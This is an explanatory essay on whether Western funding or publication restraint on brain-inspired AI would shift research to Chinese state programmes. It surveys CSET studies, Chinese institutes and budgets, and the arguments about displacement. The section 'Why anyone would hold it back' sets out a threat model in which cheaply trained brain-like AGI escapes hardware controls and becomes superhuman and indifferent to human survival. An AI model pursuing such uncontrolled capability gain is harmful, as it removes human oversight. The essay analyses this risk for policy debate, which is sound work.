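# Would Western restraint on brain-inspired AI research shift the work to China?

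## Brain-inspired AI, research restraint and displacement

Brain-inspired AI is artificial intelligence whose design draws on how brains work. Researchers pursue it partly to understand the brain and partly in the hope of building machines that learn from less data and use less power. Some people who worry about advanced AI want Western funders and scientists to hold back part of this research, because a machine that learned the way brains do might need so little hardware that nobody could control who built one. The usual reply is that the work would go ahead anyway in another country, most likely China, where the state openly funds it. Whether that reply is right depends on how much of the work would move and how much the Chinese programmes draw on Western results.

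### What counts as brain-inspired

"Brain-inspired AI" is a loose term, and Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2020) distinguish three levels of it in *China AI-Brain Research*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. On the broadest reading, all AI qualifies, because the artificial neural network, with its layers of simple units joined by weighted connections, began as a rough model of nerve cells. "Weak" brain-inspired AI aims to give a machine some skill that brains have, such as picking out an object from its background, whether or not the machine does it the way a brain does. "Strong" brain-inspired AI tries to describe mathematically what neurons compute, and then to run that on a computer. The CSET study quotes Andreas Tolias, a neuroscientist then at Baylor College of Medicine, who hoped to learn the "canonical algorithms" of the brain's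 cortex and use them to build the next generation of artificial networks.

("Strong" in this sense has nothing to do with "strong AI", an older name for AI at human level, although some researchers think the one is a precondition for the other.)

The argument about restraint concerns strongly brain-inspired AI, because holding back everything the broadest definition covers would mean holding back AI altogether, and weakly brain-inspired work reveals little about the brain. But the boundary between strong and weak work is porous. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard network for recognising images to studies of the visual cortex, and links the attention mechanism in today's chatbots to the way the cortex selects what to process. It uses the name NeuroAI for the research field in which neuroscience and AI inform each other. By this account, a finding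 about the brain can end up in mainstream AI even if nobody set out to copy a brain.

Connectomics, the mapping of the connections between neurons in a nervous system, supplies much of the raw material. In the most detailed version, teams slice preserved brain tissue, photograph the slices with electron microscopes and use AI to label and join up the images. When Hannas and colleagues wrote, the largest finished map covered some 25,000 neurons of a fly's brain. Researchers have since mapped the whole fruit fly brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections by Zador and colleagues' count. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Even a complete map shows only which cells connect, not what they do with the signals, so it does not yield behaviour by itself. It does narrow down the possible models a good deal.

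A spiking neural network is software whose units, like neurons, communicate in brief pulses, so that the timing of a pulse can carry information. Neuromorphic computing uses chips and computers built to work somewhat like networks of neurons. Intel's Loihi 2 chip, for instance, computes only when a pulse arrives. The attraction is lower energy use. Zador and colleagues put the training of a leading language model at around 50 gigawatt-hours and the brain's consumption at about 20 watts. At that rate, a brain uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years, about 14,000 times less. The worry behind the calls for restraint, however, is about the learning method and hardware that anyone can buy, so it does not depend on special chips.

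### Why anyone would hold it back

*Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain for clues to how future AI might behave, states the worry most clearly. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has roughly 100 million repeating units of similar structure. Byrnes thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings and learns vision, language or engineering from experience. For readers who doubt this, he argues separately that the brain's method should be fairly simple, because the plan for the whole brain has to fit inside a rather small genome, little evolution separates chimpanzees from humans, and the human brain invented farming, science and rockets without being redesigned. Nobody knows what the method is, and dozens of theories of the cortex's layers contradict one another. Byrnes expects someone to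 find it, "probably" within 5 to 25 years, though he has little confidence in that range.

The result would be what Byrnes calls brain-like AGI. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with human-level ability across all kinds of tasks, and the brain-like version is a hypothetical form whose learning and motivation would work much like the brain's. Byrnes guesses that roughly one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, could train it from scratch and run it at human speed. Training it would take a thousandth of the computation that went into large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, in 2022. GPT-4, from about that time, took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so brain-like AGI would take around 2 × 10²². Training on a single chip might last many months. Byrnes thinks real teams would use ten or so data-centre chips, which are still cheap and nearly untraceable.

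Tens of thousands of actors around the world would then be able to build such a system, whereas most AI policy is aimed at a handful of giant firms. Byrnes also estimates that getting from the first plainly impressive result to an AI far beyond human ability would take only 0 to 30 person-years of work. Without some conceptual breakthrough in safety, he expects that AI to be indifferent to whether people live or die. If all this is right, controls on chips and data centres come too late to do much, and the time to hold back is before the discovery, while the work consists of small groups testing and publishing toy models. Byrnes has almost no hope of regulating such groups. This argument depends mostly on the compute figure, which is a guess that *Foom & Doom 1* states without defending.

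The main doubt, raised in a long reply beneath *Foom & Doom 1*, is that cruder versions of any such method that need more computing power would come first, so someone with a far bigger cluster would automate large parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming GPU could train a superintelligence. Large language models may also reach superintelligence sooner than brain-inspired methods. Byrnes expects that they never will but admits he could be wrong, and by the autumn of 2026 Zador and colleagues, who want a different kind of AI, said that such models write working code and solve open problems in mathematics. In either case, restraint in neuroscience would delay superintelligence by less than Byrnes's account implies.

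People who share the worry also disagree about what to hold back. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues against attempts to reproduce an entire brain in software, but it allows that connectomics may do more good than harm as long as it does not try to work out the brain's learning algorithm. That exception is hard to apply because, as Hannas and colleagues describe the field, strong brain-inspired AI depends on brain maps for its "ground truth", and whoever publishes a map cannot control how others use it.

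### Funding restraint and publication restraint

Funding restraint means that a funder declines to pay for a line of research. A recent example from biology is mirror life, which would consist of organisms made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. At the end of 2024, an international group of scientists warned that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems and spread unchecked. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders have since ruled out paying for research aimed at creating such organisms. Renaissance Philanthropy stated its refusal in *Why We Won't Fund Research Towards the Creation of Mirror Organisms* (November 2025). UKRI, Britain's public research funder, only added the subject to its guidance on research open to misuse.

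Publication restraint means that researchers, journals or institutions withhold or delay results. Google DeepMind practises a version of it for commercial reasons. In spring 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made papers harder to release, as recounted in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind now holds "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Conjecture, an AI safety company, has published its internal policy for handling information that could bring AGI closer, which it adopted for safety reasons.

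Refusing a grant removes one source of funding and may prevent the research from happening. By the time a paper is delayed, the research is done, and the researchers can take what they learned to another job.

As of December 2026, no Western funder or journal appears to have adopted either kind of restraint for brain-inspired AI. The closest is a criterion in a roadmap written partly for funders. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) assesses ways neuroscience might make AI safer, including detailed brain simulations, and prefers those that help "while not drastically increasing capability". This criterion ranks proposals but doesn't commit anyone to refusing them. One co-author is Tolias, the neuroscientist whose ambitions CSET quoted to explain strong brain-inspired AI, which suggests how hard it would be to separate safe research from dangerous research in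 this field. The separation is easier for mirror life. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland that a bar on work leading directly to mirror organisms is "a simple ask", but that lines around research that might enable them are much harder to draw. Nearly everything a funder might refuse in brain research is enabling research.

Some money is moving into brain-inspired AI research. Zador and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025, urge funders and governments to invest more in NeuroAI. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026), McCaleb announced that the Astera Institute, a philanthropic organisation, has committed over $1 billion to brain-inspired AGI research over the coming decade. Astera does not see this work as sacrificing safety. Its stated goal is AGI that is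 "safe, efficient and aligned", so it is unlikely to hold back on safety grounds.

### Displacement and spillover

If some Western funders held back, this would be unilateral restraint, meaning restraint by one country or group of allies with no matching commitment from others. Displacement happens when one place gives up work and another takes it on as a result. Displacement to China would therefore be the extra growth in Chinese programmes caused by Western restraint. The total size of those programmes doesn't measure this, because it includes any work China would have done regardless.

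Scientists who lose support at home may accept offers abroad, taking with them practical know-how that never gets into papers.

Alternatively, the researchers stay and a foreign funder pays its own laboratories to take up the abandoned work. This could have happened in mirror biology. The US National Science Foundation gave $4 million in 2019 to a project to build mirror cells, but China's National Natural Science Foundation and the European Commission had also backed related work, so other funders were already interested when the Americans drew back. So far they do not seem to have stepped in. Ireland describes these projects as scaled back or abandoned, and the scientists behind the warning believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. It would be rash to expect the same of AI, because many more governments would want a cheap route to general intelligence than want a mirror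 bacterium.

A rival may also see restraint as an opening and speed up its own work, even if no researchers or projects move there. If American funders announced that they were dropping a line of research because it might lead to human-level AI on a home computer, another country's government could take the announcement as a sign that the research was promising. Researchers already point to spending elsewhere when they seek funding. Zador and colleagues, for example, cite investments around the world as a reason for urgency in their own appeal for money.

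The remaining route is domestic, since private firms and donors may take over research that public funders drop. McCaleb and Chou (2026), in *Sharpening Astera's focus*, write that public funding and private markets often miss important research, and that such areas are "ripe for philanthropy". Brain research that government agencies had given up would fit that description. Investors are also interested. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in April that Flourish, an energy-efficient AI startup led by former Meta executive Thomas Reardon, was in talks to raise money, with Google Ventures among the main investors. Research that moves to private funding in this way stays in the country, but it may pass from universities that publish to companies that do not.

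How much displacement is too much depends on the kind of progress one fears. If progress comes from thousands of laboratories adding small pieces, restraint would still slow it worldwide even if a modest share of the work moved abroad. But if Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is right, one displaced team in the right place at the right time could undo most of the benefit.

Western restraint may send some work to China, but it also reduces spillover, which is the progress one country's programme makes by using another country's published results, tools or trained people. It deprives Chinese laboratories of results they would have used, and Hannas and colleagues list "an unrivaled ability to absorb and apply foreign technical advances" among China's advantages. Restraint affects only future spillover, however. Byrnes points to 100,000 papers on the workings of the brain that are already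 public and would help any team that had grasped the broad outline.

An invented example shows how displacement and spillover combine. Suppose Western funders give up ten projects and Chinese institutes take on four of them as a result. Suppose also that the papers, software and graduates from those ten projects would have saved Chinese laboratories three projects' worth of effort. The Chinese programme then has a net gain of one project, while the West loses ten. If the spillover were worth five projects instead of three, restraint would leave the Chinese programme one project behind where it would otherwise have been. Under publication restraint, the West keeps its ten projects and China loses part of the spillover for as long as the results stay secret.

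## China's state programmes for brain-inspired intelligence

Chinese institutions already have the researchers and the willing government funders they would need to take over abandoned Western projects. Brain research entered China's national science plans in 2006, and the government made brain-inspired research a priority in 2016, a year before it had a national plan for AI as a whole. It is much harder to find out how much of the money goes to the search for the brain's learning method, which is the research that worries Byrnes.

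Much of the English-language evidence comes from one small team at CSET, led by William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources. The team reads plans, journals and institute websites in Chinese. It has also repeatedly recommended that the US government fund more such monitoring, which is a reason to check its conclusions against its own figures.

### From the 2006 science plan to the 15th Five-Year Plan

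In February 2006 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a science plan for the years to 2020 that put brain science and cognition among eight leading topics for basic research. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research body, began a ten-year project to map the brain's functional connections in 2012 and widened it to include brain-inspired AI in 2015. Hannas and colleagues trace this history in a 2020 study. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute, an American brain research centre, told them that by mid-2020 the project had yielded "only modest new scientific insights".

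The 15-year China Brain Project followed in March 2016. Its planners describe the design as "one body, two wings". The body is research into how the brain produces cognition, and the wings are the diagnosis and treatment of brain disease, and brain-inspired computing and devices that connect brains to computers. Because the project included medicine and basic neuroscience from the start, its total budget can't be counted as spending on AI. Still, the State Council's list of major science projects, published in July 2016, listed brain science and brain-inspired research fourth and did not include AI.

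A year later, in the New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, the State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Two of the plan's eight areas of basic theory concern brains. One covers combinations of human and machine intelligence, and the other covers brain-like perception, learning, memory and control. Hannas and colleagues counted the Chinese term for "brain-inspired" 20 times in the document. The plan also covers general AI built from large amounts of data, as the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* points out, so the rival approach had official support too.

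The national project on brain science and brain-inspired research, which runs to 2030, began making large-scale grants only in 2021. Its first call for proposals, that September, offered about 3.15 billion yuan of central government money for 59 topics, ranging from cognition, brain disease and child development to research tools and brain-inspired computing. In March 2026 the National Natural Science Foundation of China (2026) invited proposals under the same project on more than 30 topics, normally with one project for each, and all the work has to finish by December 2030. Applicants may add money from local governments, companies and investors, so even a complete figure for central funding would understate the total. The science ministry runs a separate project for hardware, which NYU Shanghai announced to its researchers in *“Brain-inspired Computing High-Performance Chips and Core Software”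 2026 Annual Project* (2025).

China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. The plan promises "extraordinary measures" in AI and other frontier technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Brain science and brain-inspired research is fifth of the plan's eight frontier fields, and was fourth of seven in the previous plan. Most of the new entry concerns brain function, brain disease and instruments for recording neural activity, but it ends with the explicit aim of building a brain-inspired general intelligence system. AI has its own entry at the top of the list, which covers chips, software, model design and algorithms.

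The city governments of Beijing and Shanghai have been more explicit than national planners about brain-inspired research as a route to AI. In 2023, Beijing's city government promised to support research into how neurons connect and encode information, to inspire new ways to build and train artificial neural networks. In an April 2025 programme, Shanghai's officials listed brain-inspired intelligence as one of five branches of general AI.

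### Brain-computer interfaces are a separate matter

Most of the recent Chinese news about brain technology concerns brain-computer interfaces, devices that pick up signals from the nervous system so that a person can, for example, move a cursor by thought. Engineers can build a good one without knowing how the cortex learns, because the software only has to match signals to intended movements.

Officials have promoted brain-computer interfaces heavily in 2026. The government's annual work report mentioned them for the first time in March, and the science minister, Yin Hejun, singled out chips, AI and brain-computer interfaces for national research projects (Chuncheng Evening News, 2026). The Five-Year Plan's passage on future industries includes interfaces but not brain-inspired AI (Hubei Daily, 2026). The Academy of Sciences' plan to 2030 also names AI and brain-computer interfaces among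 six priority fields but not brain-inspired AI, though the list is open-ended, according to the trade site Inside BCI (2026).

Private investment has followed. Fu Suying (2026), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces Enter a Window for Industrialisation*, puts investment in Chinese interface companies at more than 5 billion yuan in 2025, up from 200 million the year before. These investors are funding medical devices, so counting the money as spending on brain-inspired AI would badly overestimate the field. If Western funders stopped paying for research on cortical learning, it would also be a mistake to count this investment as research displaced from the West.

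Brain-computer interfaces and brain-inspired AI overlap. Electrodes that record from many neurons at once give theorists data for testing their models, and several Chinese institutes work in both fields. Growth in interfaces may therefore help brain-inspired AI indirectly, though how much is unknown.

### The main institutions

In a 2020 study, Hannas and colleagues mapped 30 Chinese institutions that combine brain research with AI. The Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, in Beijing, has perhaps the broadest programme. It opened a centre for brain-inspired intelligence in 2015, with groups that model cognition, write brain-inspired software and build robots. Zeng Yi, who runs one of its laboratories, is trying to build general AI out of spiking neural networks. The institute also used scans to produce an atlas that divides the human brain into 210 cortical and 36 subcortical regions.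 The cortex has some 16 billion neurons, or about 76 million per cortical region on average, so the atlas is far too coarse to show how neurons learn.

The academy's Shanghai brain centre, the Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology, dates from 2016 and draws on some 80 laboratories across the country. Its director at the time of the CSET study was the neuroscientist Pu Muming, who also publishes as Mu-ming Poo. It is primarily a neuroscience centre. In 2026 the State Key Laboratory of Brain Cognition and Brain-inspired Intelligence's *Application Form for Open Projects* listed seven topics for outside researchers, only one of which was brain-inspired models or algorithms. Another was embodied AI, meaning AI that learns by acting through a robot or a simulated body. A third was how neurons carry out reasoning, generalisation and decision-making. Work on that third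 topic would not usually be called AI research, but a discovery there could matter more to Byrnes's argument than most AI research does.

Beijing's city government founded the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in March 2018. The institute coordinates work among the capital's universities and the Academy of Military Science, a research body of the People's Liberation Army, and its stated mission is to make Beijing the world centre for neuroscience and brain-inspired computation. The academy's partnership with the institute shows military interest, but it does not establish what the army gains from it. The institute's best-known product so far is Beinao-1, a wireless brain implant for medical use. Li He reported in *Brain-Computer Interfaces Move from “Science Fiction” to “Practical Use”* that surgeons had placed it in seven people by March 2026.

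The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) openly aims to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, formerly a computer vision researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, founded it in 2020 with backing from the city and the science ministry. According to CSET's profile, Zhu told senior state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", China's early nuclear and space programmes. BIGAI has chosen not to build giant language models. Its slogan, "small data, big task", means that a machine should learn to do many things from little experience, whereas a language model learns one thing, predicting the next word, from trillions of words. CSET describes this as research on brain cognition and neuroscience, but much of what Zhu proposes is an architecture for goals, values and reasoning that does not try to copy what neurons compute. By the definitions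 in CSET's own 2020 study, that is mostly weak brain-inspired AI.

Tsinghua University in Beijing has had a centre for brain-inspired computing since 2014, and Zhejiang University in Hangzhou works on brain-inspired computing and interfaces. Both are best known for hardware.

CSET later counted each institution's papers in a set of 850 Chinese studies from 2018 to 2022 on abilities that AGI would need. The Institute of Automation appeared on 152, Tsinghua on 139, Zhejiang on 61 and BIGAI, founded only in 2020, on 39. Many of these papers concern ordinary machine learning, so the counts measure interest in general AI, not just in brain-inspired research.

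The budget figures below cover some of this work. They come from Hannas and colleagues' 2020 study, except the last, which comes from the 2021 call.

| Programme or institution | Documented money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Academy of Sciences brain-mapping project | 600 million yuan over ten years from 2012 | Maps of brain function, and brain-inspired AI from 2015 |
| HUST-Suzhou Institute for Brainsmatics | 450 million yuan over five years | Detailed maps of mammalian brains |
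| Chinese Institute for Brain Research | 400 million yuan a year once at full capacity | Neuroscience, interfaces and brain-inspired computing |
| G60 Brain Intelligence Innovation Park, Shanghai | US$1.5 billion, then US$2.85 billion for a second phase to the end of 2022 | Turning brain research into products |
| National brain project, first call | About 3.15 billion yuan | 59 topics, many of them medical |

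These sums can't be added together to give a budget for brain-inspired AI, because they cover different years and include both plans and grants. The largest by far is for an industrial park.

Hannas and colleagues tried to calculate how much the National Natural Science Foundation spends on brain-inspired AI, but gave up. In 2018 the foundation created a category for AI, with a subdivision for AI inspired by cognition and neuroscience. But it publishes totals by subdivision only for its general programme and minor grants. Many projects in the subdivision turned out to be conventional AI, and some research that did combine brain science and AI was funded under other disciplines. Provincial governments, universities and companies also provide money, and nobody reports it all in one place.

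### What the laboratories have built

Tsinghua's Tianjic chip, which Shi Luping's team presented in *Nature* in 2019, is the best-known result. It runs conventional and spiking neural networks side by side, which most chips do badly because the two kinds handle data differently. It has 156 cores that simulate about 40,000 neurons and 10 million connections. The team used one chip to steer a riderless bicycle that kept its balance, followed a person, avoided obstacles and obeyed spoken commands. The chip was a good piece of engineering that could run several kinds of network efficiently, but the networks had learned their tasks beforehand, so the work did not show how a brain would learn to ride.

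In September 2025 a group at the Institute of Automation released SpikingBrain, a pair of language models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Units in these models can stay inactive when they have no signal to pass on, and about 69 per cent do. The models also replace much of the standard attention mechanism, which compares every word with every other, with a method that needs less computation. On a prompt of 4 million tokens, or word fragments, the smaller model began its answer more than 100 times faster than a standard one. The group trained both models on Chinese-made MetaX chips, using about 150 billion tokens of text, around 2 per cent of what such models usually need.

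That last figure is low because the group converted an existing model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which had already learned from trillions of tokens. It doesn't reflect a brain-like ability to learn from little data. Training also used the standard mathematics. SpikingBrain is better evidence that ideas from neuroscience can make a language model more efficient to run, especially on long documents.

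Zhejiang University announced its Darwin Monkey computer in August 2025. It links 960 neuromorphic chips and can simulate more than 2 billion spiking neurons with over 100 billion connections, using about 2,000 watts. The name refers to the macaque, whose brain has roughly 6 billion neurons. The machine has about 50 connections per neuron, far fewer than the thousands typical of a real brain. The bigger limitation is that nobody has a wiring diagram of a macaque brain to load into it. Researchers can use the computer to test theories of the brain, but they still need to develop theories worth testing.

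None of the three systems contains a new general learning method taken from the brain. In 2016 a group of Shanghai neuroscientists predicted "major breakthroughs" in brain-like computers and brain-inspired AI by 2025, and they were arguably right about the computers.

### Why Chinese scientists doubted large language models

Many leading Chinese researchers have argued publicly that large language models would not reach human-level AI on their own. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected their reasons. Tang Jie, who founded the model developer Zhipu, expected bigger models to keep improving but thought that human-level AI would have to be "embodied in the world". Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, complained that the models waste computing power and do not truly understand the physical world. Zhu, the harshest critic, said that China's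 language models had climbed Everest when the goal was to reach the moon, and that they lacked causal and mathematical reasoning, among other things.

Xu Bo, the director of the Institute of Automation, and Pu of the Shanghai brain centre made the argument that bears most directly on restraint. Today's networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and then adjusts them all. Xu and Pu considered this too inefficient and proposed to improve or even replace it with "biologically plausible learning algorithms". Their candidates include rules that change a connection according to the timing of spikes, and rules that decide which short-term memories become lasting. The heads of two of China's main programmes were therefore openly interested in finding something close to what Byrnes hopes nobody will find, and they presented it as a way to make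 AI better and more efficient.

Most of these critics had an alternative to promote. Zhu and Zeng lead laboratories that exist because someone believed language models were not enough, although Tang, who builds such models for a living, had no such reason to doubt them. CSET's search of the technical literature found 78 papers from 2021 onwards, of which the team kept 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of research on the models' weaknesses. These papers show that serious researchers were working on the problem, but they are too few to show how common the critics' view was in the profession.

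Language models now solve open problems in mathematics, as even Zador and colleagues grant, so Zhu's remark about mathematical reasoning no longer holds. The objection about energy use is stronger, since training a leading model still takes far more energy than a brain uses. The case for embodiment is harder to judge, because a model that does well on text and code may still be poor at running a robot in a kitchen.

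Officials could support both sides. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Academy of Sciences, called for China to explore multiple routes to general AI, such as embodied AI and human-machine hybrids, but did not mention brain-inspired AI by name. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which the Jamestown Foundation describes as the first Chinese model widely seen as a breakthrough at the frontier. That August the State Council issued its "AI+" policy, which aims to spread large models and AI agents through industry, science and public administration. The government kept funding the alternatives but gave most of its attention to the kind of model that the critics had doubted.

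CSET gives a political reason why the state might keep funding alternatives to language models. Language models are hard to censor because nobody can fully inspect how they reach an answer. Zhu promises a system with values built in from the start, which would suit a government that wants AI to follow the Party line. If this is part of the appeal, it will remain even as language models improve.

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes the city as the test bed for an alternative path to AGI, but the project there has little to do with brains. In one half of the project, which began in 2021, the Institute of Automation and Huawei supply AI to local industry. The main system is Zidong Taichu, a large model for text, images and other data with a claimed 100 billion parameters. The other half is a "large-scale social simulator" from a Peking University institute where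 Zhu is chief scientist. It fills a virtual city with millions of simulated people so that officials can try out policies and the AI can learn from something resembling daily life.

Neither half models neurons. The only link to neuroscience in the study is that two brain-science centres are in the same development zone, which its authors call "perhaps significant". Wuhan is good evidence that the Chinese state will pay for routes to AGI other than ever-larger language models, but weak evidence about brain-inspired AI.

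### How serious the effort is

For the 2020 study, CSET had the computational neuroscientist Jennifer Wang review the Chinese work. She found that many provincial institutes had welcomed the new money in 2016 and continued their existing research. She also found a core group committed to brain-inspired research, mostly computational neuroscientists looking for general principles of computation in brain data. This group largely overlapped with the leaders of the new institutes in Beijing and Shanghai.

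The publication figures fit both halves of that verdict. By CSET's count, Chinese-language journals carried 8 papers on brain-inspired AI in 2010 and 58 in 2015. The number jumped to 102 in 2016, the year of the China Brain Project, then dipped before reaching 112 in 2019. New research rarely gets from grant to journal within a year, so part of the jump was probably old work under a new name. CSET attributes a later fall in connectomics papers to researchers increasingly presenting such work as brain-inspired AI. But relabelling alone is unlikely to explain why the numbers stayed high for three more years.

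The papers' content was also mixed. CSET used keywords to match 352 of the 561 papers from that decade to at least one hard problem, such as continual learning or planning. A matching keyword shows that an author knows about a problem, not that they have solved it. In connectomics, Wang noted, Chinese teams favoured larval zebrafish, which are transparent and cheap to study but have brains very unlike a mammal's. Wang and her co-authors saw no sign that a breakthrough to AGI was close.

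Some of the work may not be public. Qiyuan Lab, a state laboratory in Beijing with between 1,000 and 2,000 staff, is run by a major general of the People's Liberation Army and has been hiring neuroscientists since 2022, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC’s AI Push*. Very few employees mention on networking sites that they work there. But its director, Liao Xiangke, said in November 2024 that the lab's main focus was large language models, so it is not clear that Qiyuan is a secret military programme to copy the cortex.

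China spends far less on brain-inspired AI than on mainstream AI. In February 2025 Alibaba alone promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, about 120 times what the national brain project offered in its first call. The comparison is rough, because Alibaba's data centres also serve ordinary customers and much of the brain project is medicine. Excluding the medical work would widen the gap. The state also funds mainstream AI research. The first topic in the New Generation AI Major Project Office's *Guide to the First Batch of Open Projects for 2026*, for instance, is AI agents that propose hypotheses and design experiments. Published research also leans towards mainstream AI. When CSET assembled its 850 papers on the foundations of general AI, it set aside thousands on routine applications such as self-driving cars and face recognition.

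If Byrnes is right that a small group could make the discovery, the number of capable people looking for it may be a better measure of this risk than budgets. CSET's team identified 390 Chinese specialists in brain-inspired AI when it drew up a mailing list for a survey in early 2020, though only some of them would have been working on how the cortex learns. The 390 are a tiny share of China's AI workforce, but far more people than Byrnes thinks the remaining work would take.

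## The case that restraint would hand the work to China

The argument against unilateral restraint is that Western scientists would give up their say over brain-like AGI without stopping anyone else from building it. Nobody appears to have published this argument about brain-inspired AI in particular. Anyone who wants to make it has to assemble it from CSET's warnings about China, neuroscientists' appeals for funding, and the general objection that if the West slows down on AI, China won't. It then goes like this:

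1. Chinese institutions would carry on with brain-inspired AI, or speed up, if Western ones held back.
2. They could finish the work without the West.
3. A brain-like AGI that China built first would be worse for the world than one the West built first, or at least no safer.
4. So restraint would cost the West its influence over the technology and buy nothing in return.

Whether China would continue the work and whether it could finish it are factual questions, though nobody can be sure of the answers in advance. The claim about China finishing first is partly factual, because it depends on how careful Chinese developers would be, and partly a judgement about which government one would rather see in charge. The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone.

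People repeat the general objection far more often than they defend it. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* says bluntly that a Western retreat would give Beijing "a monopoly on superintelligence". On the Effective Altruism Forum, a poster called DMMF asked for arguments that China would very likely develop AGI even if Western organisations stopped, because so many people seemed to assume it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the idea took hold in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, as people came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would let whoever built it first dominate for good. American policy then focused on keeping advanced chips from China, which makes sense if AGI needs a great many chips.

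The objection is strong only against restraint by countries that act alone. *Why a research ban*, from If Anyone Builds It, for example, proposes to outlaw the publication of clever new AI algorithms, but it relies on international police and intelligence agencies to deal with anyone who continues.

### Would China carry on?

There is good evidence that Western restraint would shift the work to China. In its 2017 AI plan, China's State Council set the goal of a "first-mover advantage". *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) takes this to imply that the gap between the leader and everyone else will keep widening, because AI may learn to produce better versions of itself. According to CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, the plan treats general AI as the key to that advantage and brain-inspired AI as one way to achieve general AI. Nine years later, the 15th Five-Year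 Plan still includes the goal of a brain-inspired general intelligence system. Chinese officials adopted these goals while Western brain research was well under way, and nothing suggests that they would drop them if it stopped.

Some of the people in charge also oppose restraint on principle. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, cites a report in The Economist that named Zhu Songchun of BIGAI and the science minister, Yin Hejun, as leading opponents. The institute thought that people more concerned with safety were winning the argument in Beijing "for now".

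American export controls also give China, but not the United States, a reason to want brain-inspired AI. The controls have pushed Chinese researchers to consider other kinds of system, and brain-inspired approaches have shown promise, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, shows how tight the constraint on computing power is. It cites an analysis that projects Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic argues that talent, data and better algorithms all matter, but that each is "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient".

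If Byrnes is right that brain-like AGI could run on one gaming GPU, that last claim fails for this kind of AI, and the chip lead that American strategy relies on would give the US little advantage. A Chinese official who believed Byrnes's estimate would also have a strong reason to fund more research on the cortex. The "what about China?" objection is therefore stronger for brain-inspired AI than for the language models that most people have in mind when they raise it.

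There is much less evidence that Chinese funders would speed up because Western ones had stopped. RAND, an American policy research institute, has modelled the choice to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and dangers such as losing control of the AGI. The model suggests that incentives will favour acceleration until countries can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. That explains why two rivals might both hurry, but it doesn't show that one would hurry more after the other had dropped out. A government that was racing mainly out of fear might even slow down.

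It is also unclear how much Beijing wants AGI of any kind. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that AGI is moving up the government's list of priorities but doesn't guide Chinese AI researchers the way it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so. No major Western funder has publicly withdrawn from research on cortical learning, so there has been no direct test of how Chinese funders would respond.

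### Could China finish?

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who lead the CSET studies, have made the fullest case for taking this possibility seriously. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, they argue that the West has bet nearly everything on one approach, which they call a "monoculture". They quote François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, as saying that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". They argue that if the models stall, Western companies will have little to fall back on, while China will have spent years on several other approaches with state support. Hannas and colleagues also think that a government willing to wait may do better than companies that need quick returns.

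Their main precedent is solar power. Early this century the Chinese government decided to lead the world in solar panels, and China now makes at least 75 per cent of them. But engineers already knew how solar panels worked, and Chinese firms got ahead by making them more efficient and producing them in enormous numbers. State funding is good at supporting that kind of work. Nobody knows how the cortex learns, and it is much less obvious that state funding can produce that discovery.

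They also point out that ideas from the brain have advanced AI before. AlphaGo, the program that beat the human champions at Go, was based on deep reinforcement learning, which combines learning from rewards with layered networks modelled on how the brain processes what it senses. This is a better precedent because it involved a new method, but it is not much of an argument for state planning, since AlphaGo came from DeepMind, a private laboratory in London that Google owned.

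The CSET team acknowledges the limits of its evidence. In 2022 it wrote that cutting-edge research "historically had not been China's forte" and that virtually all Chinese technology programmes benefit from foreign know-how. If the brain programmes rely heavily on Western results, Western restraint would slow them too. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) admits that a few analysts who read Chinese, plus the occasional goodwill visit, provide only "a fractional view" of what is going on. It also says that giving AI a body will not automatically lead to AGI, and that much of the research may just produce more useful robots.

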